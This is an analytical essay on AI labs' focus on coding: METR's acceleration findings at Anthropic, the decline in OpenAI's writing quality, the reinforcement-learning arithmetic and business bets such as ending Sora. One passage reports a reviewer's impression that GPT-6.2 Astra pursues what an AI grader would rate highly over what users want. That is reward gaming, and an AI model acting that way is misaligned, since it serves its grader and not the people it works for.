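METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), tests public models on abilities that matter for AI research. It extends METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. In METR's earlier results, the time horizon had doubled about every four months. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

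Models kept improving exponentially on some tasks but remained weaker where judgement mattered, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Labs routinely design evaluations, so the failure to produce useful tests is quite a serious limitation. It also fits labs' heavy use of checkable tasks in training.

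Even on coding, tests may exaggerate what agents can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons based on benchmarks with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use agents. At an 80% success rate, Naam estimated that the best models had a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours as of September. This was 133 times his central estimate for work inside OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google. These ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

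An 80% horizon of 12 minutes and a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours can both be true if success falls slowly as tasks get longer. In that case, unreliability limits the agents more than task length does. Some tasks that staff give them may also be impossible or badly described, which would keep the success rate below 80% however good the agents were. Naam's comparison is still a good reason not to use benchmark horizons to estimate how much time a lab saves.

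METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest anyone has come to measuring faster model progress. Anthropic gave METR data on its training, its compute and the scores of unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's part in the research probably caused most of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports these figures and adds that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

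Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public evidence is mainly the trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Mowshowitz thinks the scores of unreleased models rule out the possibility that capabilities jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and then went on improving at the old pace. He reports that including those models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. The public models alone could fit a single jump, which extra compute might explain, because Mythos Preview reportedly belonged to a new tier of models larger than Anthropic's Opus models. More frequent releases can also look like faster progress, so one of Epoch AI's methods of testing for acceleration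 fills in the gaps between releases.

The catch-up formula gives an idea of how much the doubling in research speed would help a lab catch up. If AI caused 60% of the increase, it made research 1.6 times as fast. A lab that had diverted half its effort for six months would then catch up 11 months after the diversion began. With the same 60% share, it would need about 23 months if the total acceleration was only 1.3 times, and about eight and a half if it was 3 times.

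An AI contribution of 1.6 would also fit Anthropic's estimates well, since the earlier formula gave the same figure for a fourfold speed-up in people's work. If AI had caused the whole doubling, people's work would probably have to matter more to the pace of research than Anthropic assumed.

Anthropic has a formal threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than more compute or other inputs. Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already met it. METR's range is wide, however, and it is also possible that progress is only 1.3 times as fast,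 well short of the threshold.

The evidence on OpenAI's models is mixed. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's perplexity data have broken from their earlier trend, but two measures of capability, ECI and METR's MCI, have not. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing between ten equally likely ones.

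METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model might predict each token much better than its predecessor but gain less from reasoning at length, so it would not improve as much at difficult tasks. If METR is right, OpenAI's pretraining could have sped up considerably without its models improving any faster at such tasks. METR says the note was reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

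### Tracing the gain back to the choice of coding

Even if AI has doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, it is hard to tell how much of the speedup came from the decision to favour coding, because compute grew at the same time. Compute was already growing before October 2025, so continued growth at the same rate can't explain why progress sped up, but faster growth could.

Subtracting the effect of extra compute would not fully solve this, because some of that compute may be a result of the decision. Sales of coding models help pay for chips. Subtracting all of the extra compute would therefore underestimate what the decision achieved, but subtracting none of it would credit coding with chips that investors would have paid for anyway.

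Success rates are hard to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to give agents, and those choices change as agents improve. Suppose that in March researchers hand over 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, and agents complete 50% of the easy tasks and 5% of the hard ones. The overall success rate is 41%. By October agents complete 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, but researchers now hand over 30 easy tasks and 70 hard ones. The overall rate falls to 38% even though agents have become much better at both. If researchers had instead learned to avoid the tasks that agents fail at, the rate could have risen without any improvement in the agents.

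The main limitation is that METR had no comparison lab. It compared Anthropic with Anthropic's own past, which can show an acceleration but not what would have happened if Anthropic had put less into coding. Suppose one lab favoured coding, and its models' improvement on some index rose from 1 point a month to 2. Another lab kept its people on other work, bought its coding tools, and went from 1 point a month to 1.7. The first lab's decision gained it 0.3 points a month over buying the tools, not the full point that a comparison with its own past would suggest.

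Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can't serve as the second lab, because all of them build their own coding models. A smaller company that buys its coding tools would differ from them in compute, staff and almost everything else. If its research did speed up, that would be partly because another lab had prioritized coding and sold it the resulting tools.

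## What happens to abilities that receive less effort

When a lab moves effort into coding, other abilities get less of it. The best-documented case so far is writing at OpenAI. When the company launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it advertised a model that "feels more natural" to talk to and helps people improve their prose. Its announcement of GPT-5.2 that December was mostly about spreadsheets, presentations, code and long projects. Search Engine Journal noted that writing came up only briefly, in a claim that technical writing had improved. Users soon complained that the new model's prose was "unwieldy" and "hard to read".

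### GPT-5.2 and its successors

Altman gave his explanation on January 26, 2026, at a town hall for developers that OpenAI had planned to stream live on YouTube (ASCII.jp, 2026). He was answering a question from Raindrop's technology chief, who said GPT-4.5 was the first model he had found truly good at writing, according to the transcript in Wallstreetcn's *We really messed up"! Ultraman rarely live-streams "reflection* (2026). The technology chief said GPT-5 was clearly the better agent, but its abilities seemed to him to have become uneven, much stronger in programming than in prose.

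Altman accepted the criticism but said OpenAI had favoured reasoning and coding "for good reason". He said later versions of GPT-5 would "hopefully" write much better than GPT-4.5. He also argued that even a coding model should write well, because the apps it builds contain text and it has to explain itself to users. By good writing he meant clear thinking, which doesn't require ornate prose. He called intelligence surprisingly fungible, meaning that a model can apply it to different uses, and expected a single model to reason, code and write well.

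The two halves of Altman's answer are hard to reconcile. If intelligence is as fungible as he says, a model that reasons much better should also write better, even if nobody works on its writing. Perhaps GPT-5.2 had the ability and lacked only the tuning to bring it out. Altman also didn't estimate how much coding gained from the extra effort, or how little effort would have kept the prose at its old level, so we have only his word that the priority was right.

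No one outside OpenAI knows how much ChatGPT 5.2's writing declined. TechRadar's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘screwed up’ the writing quality on ChatGPT 5.2* describes strong complaints from users, but an earlier TechRadar comparison had found the model about equal to Google's Gemini 3 across a range of tests. The best evidence that the writing got worse is that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said so against his own interest.

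OpenAI's first repair came five weeks after the town hall, when *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) promised richer prose and a less overbearing tone, with fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." The post gives percentages for accuracy, such as 26.8% fewer invented facts on high-stakes questions when the model can search the web. For writing, it gives two poems about a Philadelphia mailman's last round, one from the older model and one from the newer, and OpenAI's opinion that the newer one is better. The newer poem does have more concrete detail, but OpenAI chose the example. If five weeks were enough to fix part of the problem, that part could probably have been avoided with little effort, unless the work had started before the town hall.

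GPT-5.5 followed in April. Every, a newsletter company that tries out new models on its own work, called it OpenAI's best model for writing since GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o (*Vibe Check*, 2026). That doesn't settle whether it was better than GPT-4.5, as Altman had promised it would be. Katie Parrott, a staff writer at Every, went back to using OpenAI for her writing, though she still noticed over-smoothed transitions and overused constructions. She hadn't used ChatGPT for writing in almost a year, so she had stopped well before GPT-5.2 came out.

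It isn't clear that writing recovered because OpenAI gave it more effort. GPT-5.5 had a new base model, whereas GPT-5.4 used the same pretraining as earlier GPT-5 models, and Brockman told Kantrowitz that better pretraining makes every later stage easier. Coding improved along with writing in GPT-5.5, which scored 62.5 on Every's test of senior-level engineering, compared with the low 30s for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

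The gap between technical ability and communication appeared again in November with GPT-6.2 Astra. Zhang (2026) tested the model for the Chinese technology site ifanr in *深度实测 GPT-6.2* and found it excellent at 3D modelling, games and web design but still weak at writing, long tasks and communication. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported mostly negative feedback and described a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. In his launch message, Altman conceded that there was "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with" and said OpenAI would prioritise this in upcoming releases.

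This is the second time in ten months that Altman has launched or defended a very capable model while promising to fix how it communicates later. The complaint is somewhat broader than the one about GPT-5.2, since being nice to work with covers more than prose.

### How an ability gets worse

Writing can decline because it gets no new training, because training for something else damages it, or because nobody measures it.

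If an ability gets no new training while competitors improve, users will think it has become worse, even though the model should be as good at it as before. The bigger problem comes when the lab replaces the base model. Tuning adjusts one particular set of weights, and a new base has different ones, so the lab has to redo much of the work on tone and style. If the people who did that work last time have moved to coding agents, the new model may start out less polished than the old one.

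Training a model on code can damage its prose because the same weights produce both. Each adjustment that makes a correct bug fix more likely also slightly changes how the model writes a condolence letter. In the extreme case, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, the model loses abilities it had before. More mildly, a model that spends most of its practice reporting on code changes might begin to write everything like a status report. Labs can limit the damage by mixing other tasks into the training, or by penalising the model when its answers stray too far from those of an earlier version. Mixing in other tasks uses compute, and the penalty slows the learning that the lab wants.

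An ability's decline can last longest when nobody measures it. Writing about GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI described tone and conversational flow as "nuanced problems that don’t always show up in benchmarks". It had a similar problem in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and abruptly cut off access to older models. Altman told reporters afterwards, according to Platformer, that the company had assumed almost everyone would be happy with an upgrade. It had not planned for many people's attachment to a particular model.

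A lab that checks for a decline in prose can still easily miss a small one. Suppose readers compare stories from the old and new versions of a model and prefer the new version's story 47% of the time. The standard error of that percentage is about 0.5/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, so the three-point shortfall from 50% reaches twice the standard error only at around 1,100 comparisons. At five minutes each, those comparisons take more than 90 hours of reading, while a program can run 1,100 coding tests overnight.

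A lab that compares each version only with the one before it could approve five such declines in a row. In the usual statistical model for paired comparisons, the odds multiply:

(0.47/0.53)^5 = 0.55

Odds of 0.55 to 1 mean that readers would choose the fifth version over the original only about 35% of the time, even though nobody at the lab would have seen a worrying drop between one version and the next.

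Altman's explanation suggests that GPT-5.2's writing received too little training, but the complaints would fit damage from other training or poor measurement equally well, and more than one of these may have contributed. How hard the problem is to fix depends on the cause. A lab can restore a neglected tone with a few weeks of tuning. If coding training is making the prose worse, the problem will return with every new round of that training until the lab changes the training mix.

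### Why prose is harder to train than code

Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI started with mathematics and programming problems, which have a "perfect verifier", and that much of the progress since has come from widening the range of work a grader can evaluate. Poems are still hard to grade, so OpenAI has had less opportunity to train its models to write them.

The arithmetic inside a common form of reinforcement learning, known as GRPO, makes the difficulty clearer. The model attempts the same task several times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program calculates

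advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a model tries a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice. If a correct attempt scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes the correct attempts more likely, as the lab wants.

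Suppose the model writes eight stories of equal quality, and the grader gives two of them 7.1 out of 10 and the rest 7.0. The average is 7.025 and the standard deviation is 0.043, so the advantages are again 1.73 and −0.58. The training program therefore pushes the model towards the two higher-scoring stories as strongly as it did towards the two correct answers.

If the extra tenth of a point is random, these pushes mostly cancel out over thousands of stories, and the lab has only wasted compute. If the grader consistently gives that tenth to stories with a wistful last line, the pushes add up, and the model learns to end everything wistfully. A small bias in the grader can therefore do much more harm than a large amount of noise. Labs can reduce the problem by not dividing by the spread of scores in each group, or by skipping groups with nearly equal scores, but then they learn less from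 the stories they generate.

Brockman's remedy is a rubric, with a capable model as the grader. For a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler, the rubric might have five items:

- It asks for a specific repair.
- It says when the fault began.
- It gives a deadline.
- It contains no threats.
- It is under 200 words.

The grader checks the letter against each item, and the score is the share of items the letter meets. This replaces one vague judgement with several that a model can make fairly reliably. It also spreads the scores out, so the advantages reflect real differences.

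But a dull letter that meets every criterion scores 1.0, while a far more persuasive one of 210 words scores 0.8. Training with a rubric rewards the qualities that somebody managed to write down. These may be most of what matters in office documents, but probably not in fiction. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, its main release of September 2026, as its best model for following existing templates, and says its documents match the user's own writing style. A grader can check both against an example, though OpenAI doesn't say how it graded them. Progress of this kind doesn't show whether a model has become better at writing poems.

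Training with AI graders can also teach a model to please those graders. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what such a grader would rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. This is one reviewer's impression and doesn't establish how OpenAI trained the model, but such behavior is what one would expect if a lab extended reinforcement learning to open-ended work faster than it improved its graders.

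Labs also learn about the quality of a model's prose from its users. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3 Instant directly reflected user feedback on tone and flow. Feedback from millions of users is harder to game than a rubric, although users sometimes reward flattery. Most of this feedback arrives only after release, which would help explain why labs find coding faults before launch but prose faults afterwards.

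### Whether mathematics training carries over

This would matter less if training on checkable tasks improved other abilities too. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested that idea in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* by training Qwen3-14B-Base, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, only on mathematics problems.

The researchers trained some versions with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked answers word by word. The answers came from a larger Qwen model, and the researchers kept only those with a correct final result. One set of answers included the larger model's long reasoning and another did not. The researchers trained another version using reinforcement learning with GRPO. This version wrote its own solutions and was scored only on whether the final answer was right.

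| Version of the model | Mathematics | Coding | Following instructions | Non-reasoning average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 29.7 | 69.2 | 45.7 |
| Fine-tuned on long reasoning | 49.8 | 21.9 | 42.3 | 21.1 |
| Fine-tuned without long reasoning | 32.3 | 23.5 | 41.4 | 29.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 40.6 | 70.0 | 53.2 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers. The last column averages four tests: following instructions, answering questions about a passage, common sense about time, and spotting invented statements.

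Training on mathematics with reinforcement learning raised coding scores by 11 points and did not harm other abilities. Fine-tuning on long reasoning improved mathematics nearly as much, but it lowered coding scores by 8 points and cut the average score on non-reasoning tasks by more than half. So training on mathematics can weaken even a closely related ability like coding, and the training method matters more than the subject.

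Some of these changes probably have little to do with ability. The score for spotting invented statements fell from 35.7 to 2.3 after fine-tuning on long reasoning, but the model seems to have stopped answering in the expected form rather than lost the knowledge. Some of the gains probably have little to do with ability either. All three kinds of training raised the score on a planning test from 10.7 to between 65 and 70, perhaps because a raw base model is bad at answering test questions. Questions about a passage, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2, account for 60% of the non-reasoning gain from reinforcement learning. The score for following instructions hardly changed.

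Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 existing open models using a transferability index, which divides a model's average relative gain on other tasks by its average relative gain in mathematics and multiplies by 100. A positive index means that the model improved on the other tasks as well as in mathematics. Models trained with reinforcement learning consistently scored higher than fine-tuned ones, whatever their size or family.

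The index's sign is more reliable than its size. On non-reasoning tasks, the index is −41 for the version fine-tuned on long reasoning and −250 for the version fine-tuned without it, although the second version lost fewer points. The second version had barely improved at mathematics, so the formula divides its losses by a very small number.

The researchers argue that fine-tuning pulls a model towards somebody else's wording, while reinforcement learning mostly makes some of the model's own answers more likely. The evidence on word choice supports this explanation. After reinforcement learning, the words whose ranking changed most were logical ones such as "But" and "So", whereas fine-tuning also moved many words unrelated to the task. Their measurements of the model's internal activity fit the explanation less well. On non-reasoning tasks, this activity shifted by similar amounts, 36.9 units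 after reinforcement learning and 38.2 after fine-tuning on long reasoning, yet the model trained with reinforcement learning improved and the fine-tuned model lost half its score.

This is mildly reassuring for frontier labs, which do much of their coding and mathematics training with reinforcement learning. But the experiment used a small model and a small set of problems. Labs train for far longer, which gives a model more time to drift, and they usually combine the two methods. None of the study's twelve benchmarks measures whether people would enjoy reading the model's writing, so a model could do well on all of them and still write the kind of prose that people complained about in GPT-5.2.

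The more recent evidence from frontier models is less controlled, and it is mixed. GPT-5.5 improved at both engineering and writing. But in November, METR's tests showed steady gains on checkable tasks and much weaker results where judgement mattered.

### Where coding ability did spread

Office work is the strongest example for people who think that investment in coding benefits nearly everyone. Brockman told Kantrowitz that he used to think of Codex as a tool for programmers. He came to believe that the underlying technology was "mostly not about code at all", because a coding agent has to manage a lot of context, use tools and keep going until it solves a problem. Those skills are just as useful for office tasks such as working on a budget.

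A member of OpenAI's communications team, for example, connected Codex to Slack and email and had it sort through a lot of feedback. Kantrowitz had heard of someone who asked Codex to help edit a video, and it built a plug-in for Adobe Premiere and began dividing the footage into chapters. Parrott, the writer at Every, was adapting her writing plug-in to run in Codex too.

By August, Codex was replacing ChatGPT at the centre of OpenAI's product plans, according to ifanr's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a summary of Heath's TIME cover story, *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot* (2026). The company was also building Codex's agent abilities into ChatGPT Work. Customers who had never written code were by then benefiting considerably from OpenAI's work on coding, for example when they wanted a slide deck.

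Coding had supplied the hard part of office work, an agent that can work through a long task, but office work also needed training of its own. In April Brockman said that Codex was still quite hard to use for people who weren't software engineers, because they ran into errors that only a developer would understand. OpenAI later gave GPT-6 Astra what it calls "targeted training for professional environments". Office work is also unusually close to coding, because a program can check a spreadsheet's formulas and inspect a presentation file, while there is no comparable way to check something like a wedding speech.

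OpenAI kept supporting image generation for different reasons. Brockman said it is very popular in ChatGPT and, unlike Sora, shares the GPT architecture, so work on the main models helps it too.

This is a sound argument for keeping abilities on a shared design, but a shared design protects them less than it seems to. Writing is closer to coding than images are, because the same model produces both prose and code, yet writing quality still fell in GPT-5.2. A lab can improve a shared model's prose by training a better base model, as may have happened with GPT-5.5, but the next round of coding training can unintentionally make it worse again.

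## Four choices and how opinions of them changed

Altman defended OpenAI's decision to put coding ahead of prose before most of its results were known. Opinions of a choice like this can reverse within about a year. In May 2025, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought Anthropic was heading for "a much smaller ceiling" than OpenAI or Google (*Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code*, Interconnects). In June 2026, Celia's *Deconstructing Anthropic* reported that private share trading valued Anthropic above OpenAI, and attributed much of this to Anthropic's focus on code.

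### Anthropic's turn to coding

Anthropic's reputation for foresight owes a lot to one internal document from 2021. Celia mentions it, but the story comes from an interview that Amol Avasare, Anthropic's head of growth, gave to the podcaster Lenny Rachitsky in April 2026. In the transcript, Lenny's Newsletter's *Anthropic’s $1B to $19B growth run* (2026), Avasare describes a paper that Ben Mann, a co-founder, wrote a few months after Anthropic started, on why the company should work only on AI coding. Avasare said the company focused on coding because it looked commercially promising and because better coding models would speed up research.

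Avasare joined in 2024 and didn't know where colleagues had shared the paper, so he can confirm that it exists but not how much it influenced anyone in 2021. He also said Mann wrote it long before anyone knew how large the market was. That may be true, but Anthropic wasn't the only lab with the idea. OpenAI released its original Codex model in 2021 too, and it led to GitHub Copilot, the first well-known AI coding assistant, according to Latent Space's *How GPT5 + Codex took over Agentic Coding*.

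Anthropic didn't stick to Mann's plan either. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, says in TechCrunch's *Anthropic's Jared Kaplan on the Future of AI Agents* (2025) that the company set out in 2022 to build a dialogue agent, because people can get a lot done by talking to someone and asking for things. Celia says Anthropic had favoured coding when money was short, dropped the idea once it could afford to build a more general model, and came back to coding after ChatGPT had taken the consumer market. Celia calls the sequence half foresight and half luck.

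Some of the luck came from a safety decision. Anthropic had a chatbot before ChatGPT came out but chose not to release it, because the team didn't want to set off an arms race. Avasare thinks that if Anthropic had launched first, it and OpenAI might have ended up in each other's markets, though he added that it's always hard to say in hindsight.

By late 2024 Anthropic's managers had much better evidence than Mann had in 2021. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had come out in June 2024, and programmers liked it. Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, had used other companies' models by default. Its staff compared the available models in offline tests, in their own daily work and in trials on users, and were surprised by how much better Sonnet was. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, gave this account in an interview on Anthropic's website. Anthropic probably would not have published a less flattering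 one, but Cursor's own business depended on its choice of default model.

Anthropic stopped investing in chatbots at the end of 2024 and concentrated on complex tasks such as research and coding, Kaplan said in *Anthropic launches Claude 4, its most powerful AI model yet*, a May 2025 CNBC story on NBC Miami. The main alternative was to keep competing with ChatGPT for ordinary users. Anthropic could also have built image and video models, as OpenAI and Google did. Neither looked easy for the smallest of the three companies, so Anthropic gave up less than it would have in 2022.

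Anthropic's leaders were not sure they were right. Celia quotes Amodei as saying in 2024 that he didn't know whether the company's bets were correct, but that being right even half the time would be very valuable. Avasare recalls that during planning for 2025, in his second week at the company, the more ambitious of two revenue targets alarmed colleagues. Amodei thought Anthropic could beat it, while Avasare thought there was "absolutely no way".

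The following May, Lambert considered coding a good business for Anthropic but a weak way to overtake OpenAI and Google. He asked why, if the best coding model led to the best general model, the benefits had not begun to appear. Claude 4 was falling behind on general benchmarks. He thought compute and human attention limited progress more than the ability to write software did, so he expected better coding to bring "very strong marginal gains" but not to be decisive. He was more hopeful about agents, which he thought might reach a far bigger market than software if one company's model was well ahead.

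Lambert's prediction about the size of the business now looks wrong. Anthropic's annualised revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, was $2 billion in early 2025. Rachitsky put it at about $4 billion in mid-2025, $9 billion at the end of the year and $19 billion by February 2026. Celia put it at $45 billion in June.

His observation about research has held up better. METR dates the acceleration in Anthropic's models from October 2025, five months after he wrote, so there was probably little of it to see at the time. Faster research therefore can't explain the growth in Anthropic's revenue from $1 billion to about $5 billion by September 2025. A lab that sold good coding models could have had the same early success without any gain in research speed.

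In June 2026 Celia wrote that the results confirmed coding as the most important direction, "overshadowing everything else". The results do show that coding was a very good direction for Anthropic, but not that it was better than the alternatives, because Anthropic didn't pursue those seriously enough to allow a comparison.

Anthropic has since returned to some of the work it dropped. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Is Making Claude Chatbot More Appealing to Consumers* (2026) reported in May that employees had been improving Claude's answers to personal questions about health, travel and recipes since late 2025. The pause in chatbot investment therefore lasted about a year. A temporary diversion like this is much easier to justify than a permanent one, as the catch-up formula showed.

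Anthropic's lead in coding had also largely disappeared by September 2026, when Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) compared the company's new model with the leading ones. The figures are percentages.

| Coding benchmark | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | SWE-2 (Cognition) | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3 | 50.9 | 50.0 | 44.2 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 73.0 | 68.5 |
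| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89.9 | 91.4 | 92.8 | 88.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 57.9 | 55.8 | 27.3 | 21.5 |

Cognition sells SWE-2 and runs FrontierCode, so its own column deserves some caution, but the company has no obvious reason to favour OpenAI over Anthropic. Astra is ahead of Fable on three of the four tests, mostly by small margins. Anthropic's choice made it a large company, but the "uncontested" dominance that Latent Space described lasted only a little over a year.

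### OpenAI's contest winners and real code

OpenAI ended that dominance after a slow start. It had been working on code for as long as Anthropic, and its models did very well in programming contests. Brockman told Latent Space in August 2025 that the models that won OpenAI gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad had also won gold at the International Olympiad in Informatics.

A model can be very good at coding contests without having practised the skills needed to work on a company's software. A contest problem usually fits on a page, gives exact rules and comes with tests that decide whether the answer is right. A company's software might run to a million lines, with outdated documentation and two functions that do nearly the same job. An agent asked to add a discount code to an online shop has to find the few files that matter among thousands, avoid breaking the tax calculation,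 and cope when the user changes her mind halfway through.

Contests were still a sensible place to start, because their problems are checkable and they helped labs learn to train reasoning. Labs could instead have built practice environments from real software much earlier, though that work is slower and more tedious. Anthropic was doing this by the spring of 2025. Lambert quoted a description of its team for reinforcement learning on code as "singularly focused on solving SWE" (software engineering), and not on contest programming or competition mathematics.

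By April 2026, Brockman agreed that OpenAI had chosen badly here. He told Kantrowitz that the company had put less effort into the "last mile of usability" than into contests. This was easier to admit by then because he could also say that OpenAI had fixed the problem.

Accounts differ on when the correction began. In September 2025 Brockman said OpenAI had set a goal at the start of that year to build an agentic software engineer by the end of it. In 2026 he said the serious work on messy code began in the middle of 2025. Both can be true if the company set the goal in January and took some months to see what it was missing. Celia says OpenAI "only woke up" in March 2026, when it cut Sora and made coding its top priority. That is clearly too late, because Latent Space was already celebrating "the great OpenAI coding comeback" six months earlier.

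The comeback hardly showed up in the best-known benchmark. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for coding agents, scored 74.5% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real open-source projects. The ordinary GPT-5 had scored 74.9% on a slightly smaller set of the same tasks. Developers' opinions of OpenAI's models had nonetheless changed a great deal in the previous month. Latent Space attributed this to qualities the benchmark doesn't measure, such as answering simple requests quickly and persisting with hard ones, sometimes for seven hours. OpenAI had also made Codex available in the terminal, in the cloud, inside code editors and as a reviewer of other people's changes. The editor version had 800,000 installs in two and a half weeks.

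Early opinions of GPT-5 itself had been poor. Latent Space blamed people who reacted to headlines without using the model on real work. The newsletter's author, who had early access to GPT-5 for a video aimed at developers, wrote that his own opinion had also shifted, but sooner than most people's. The episode shows how unreliable a verdict can be in a model's first week.

In April 2026 Brockman said that people who compared the tools directly tended to prefer OpenAI's, though its models were still weaker at building the front end, the part of a program that users see. Cognition's scores five months later support his claim that OpenAI had caught up.

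The neglect set OpenAI back roughly a year in a market that was growing severalfold annually. The fast recovery makes the original choice look worse in one respect, because if one focused team could close most of the gap in well under a year, OpenAI could probably have staffed that team in 2024 without giving up much else. But the recovery relied on reasoning models that contest problems had helped to train, and a team that started in 2024 would have had weaker models to work with.

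### The end of Sora

OpenAI's decision to end Sora as a product in the spring of 2026 is much harder to judge. Video ranked below the two uses of compute that Brockman had put at the top, and work on Sora did little for the GPT models because its design was separate from theirs. Brockman insisted to Kantrowitz that the decision was about "sequencing and timing", not the relative importance of video and text. Text models were starting to do things that OpenAI had long hoped for, and he wanted to push them while they were improving fast.

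Brockman's example was a physicist who had worked on a problem for some time, gave it to an OpenAI model and had a solution 12 hours later. "When you see something like that, you have to double down," he said. The story is a good reason to expect a lot from text models, but it is little evidence of whether the next thousand chips would have improved those models more than they were improving Sora.

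OpenAI could have kept a smaller video product with tight limits on use, licensed the model to a company with spare chips, or cut something else. Instead, it kept the research programme and redirected it towards robotics, which Brockman expects to be transformative but described as still partly in the research phase. A video model has to predict how a scene will change, and a robot that can predict what happens when it pushes a cup towards the edge of a table needs less trial and error.

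Kantrowitz criticized the decision to end Sora, pointing out that OpenAI seemed to be winning with consumers and had been making real progress with the product. Celia, writing in June 2026, thought the mistake was having so many side projects in the first place. In her view, OpenAI's leaders rarely refuse a hard-working team, and Sora was one of several products the company launched and then failed to keep developing. Her view implies that OpenAI was right to end Sora and should have done it sooner.

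Other companies' results show that video can at least earn money. MiniMax's annualised revenue reached $800 million by August 26, 2026, mostly from businesses paying for its video and language models, according to a briefing published with The Information's *Inside Cognition’s Booming Growth, High Cash Burn*. The briefing didn't separate the two kinds of model. Even if all $800 million had come from video, it would equal less than 2% of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. OpenAI has far more users than MiniMax and might have earned several times as much, but revenue on that scale still wouldn't settle the question. The answer depends on how much Sora would have earned for each chip it used, and OpenAI hasn't published Sora's revenue or its chip use.

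OpenAI's later models can't settle the question either. When he was interviewed, Brockman was looking forward to Spud, a new base model that he described as about two years' worth of research. A model like that would have come out, and probably impressed people, even if OpenAI had kept Sora going in the spring of 2026. The chips freed that spring could have affected later models more, but a great deal of new compute affected those models too.

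In September Brockman still defended the decision. The robotics research may take years to produce anything, and it now lacks the users and income of a video product. If robots turn out to need good video models, OpenAI will have kept some of the right people, but a company that kept selling video might have better models.

### Other companies that chose code early

Anthropic was far from the only company to think coding was the way to more general AI. Several younger companies were at least as focused and have done less well. Celia's study, like much of the commentary on Anthropic, instead compares it with OpenAI and Google, which spread their efforts more widely, and this makes focus look like the cause of success.

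Magic is the closest to a pure test of the acceleration argument. Eric Steinberger started the company in 2022, after concluding that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, was nearer than he had thought. He planned to automate the software engineering needed to get there, according to Sequoia Capital's *Founder Eric Steinberger on Magic’s Counterintuitive Approach to Pursuing AGI*. This plan made the acceleration argument the company's whole purpose at a time when Anthropic was building a dialogue agent. Steinberger also believed that a company had to train its own large models.

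Four years later, Magic is still mainly a research company. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), published on September 8, reported matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the computation, at a cost of around half a million dollars. A run costing about $4 million then beat every publicly available open base model at predicting text. These results are remarkable for a company that says it doesn't yet have 100,000 chips. But Magic measured perplexity, and OpenAI's recent models suggest that a large improvement in perplexity needn't bring an equal improvement at difficult tasks. *Magical Labs*, a summary on the jobs site Simplify and not a strong source, puts Magic's funding at $768 million by October 2026 and says it has no broadly released model. Choosing code early hasn't made Magic a leader so far, though it may yet become important.

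Poolside chose code in 2023. Its founders, the software developer Eiso Kant and GitHub's former technology chief Jason Warner, argued in *First Code, Then AGI* (Bronsdon, 2025) for starting with code and then moving on to AGI. Investors were enthusiastic. Reuters reported in *Nvidia to invest up to $1 billion in AI startup Poolside* (2025) that in October 2025 the company was seeking $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, four times its previous one. It already had commitments of more than $1 billion, including roughly $700 million from existing investors. Nvidia planned to invest $500 million initially and up to $1 billion if Poolside met its fundraising targets.

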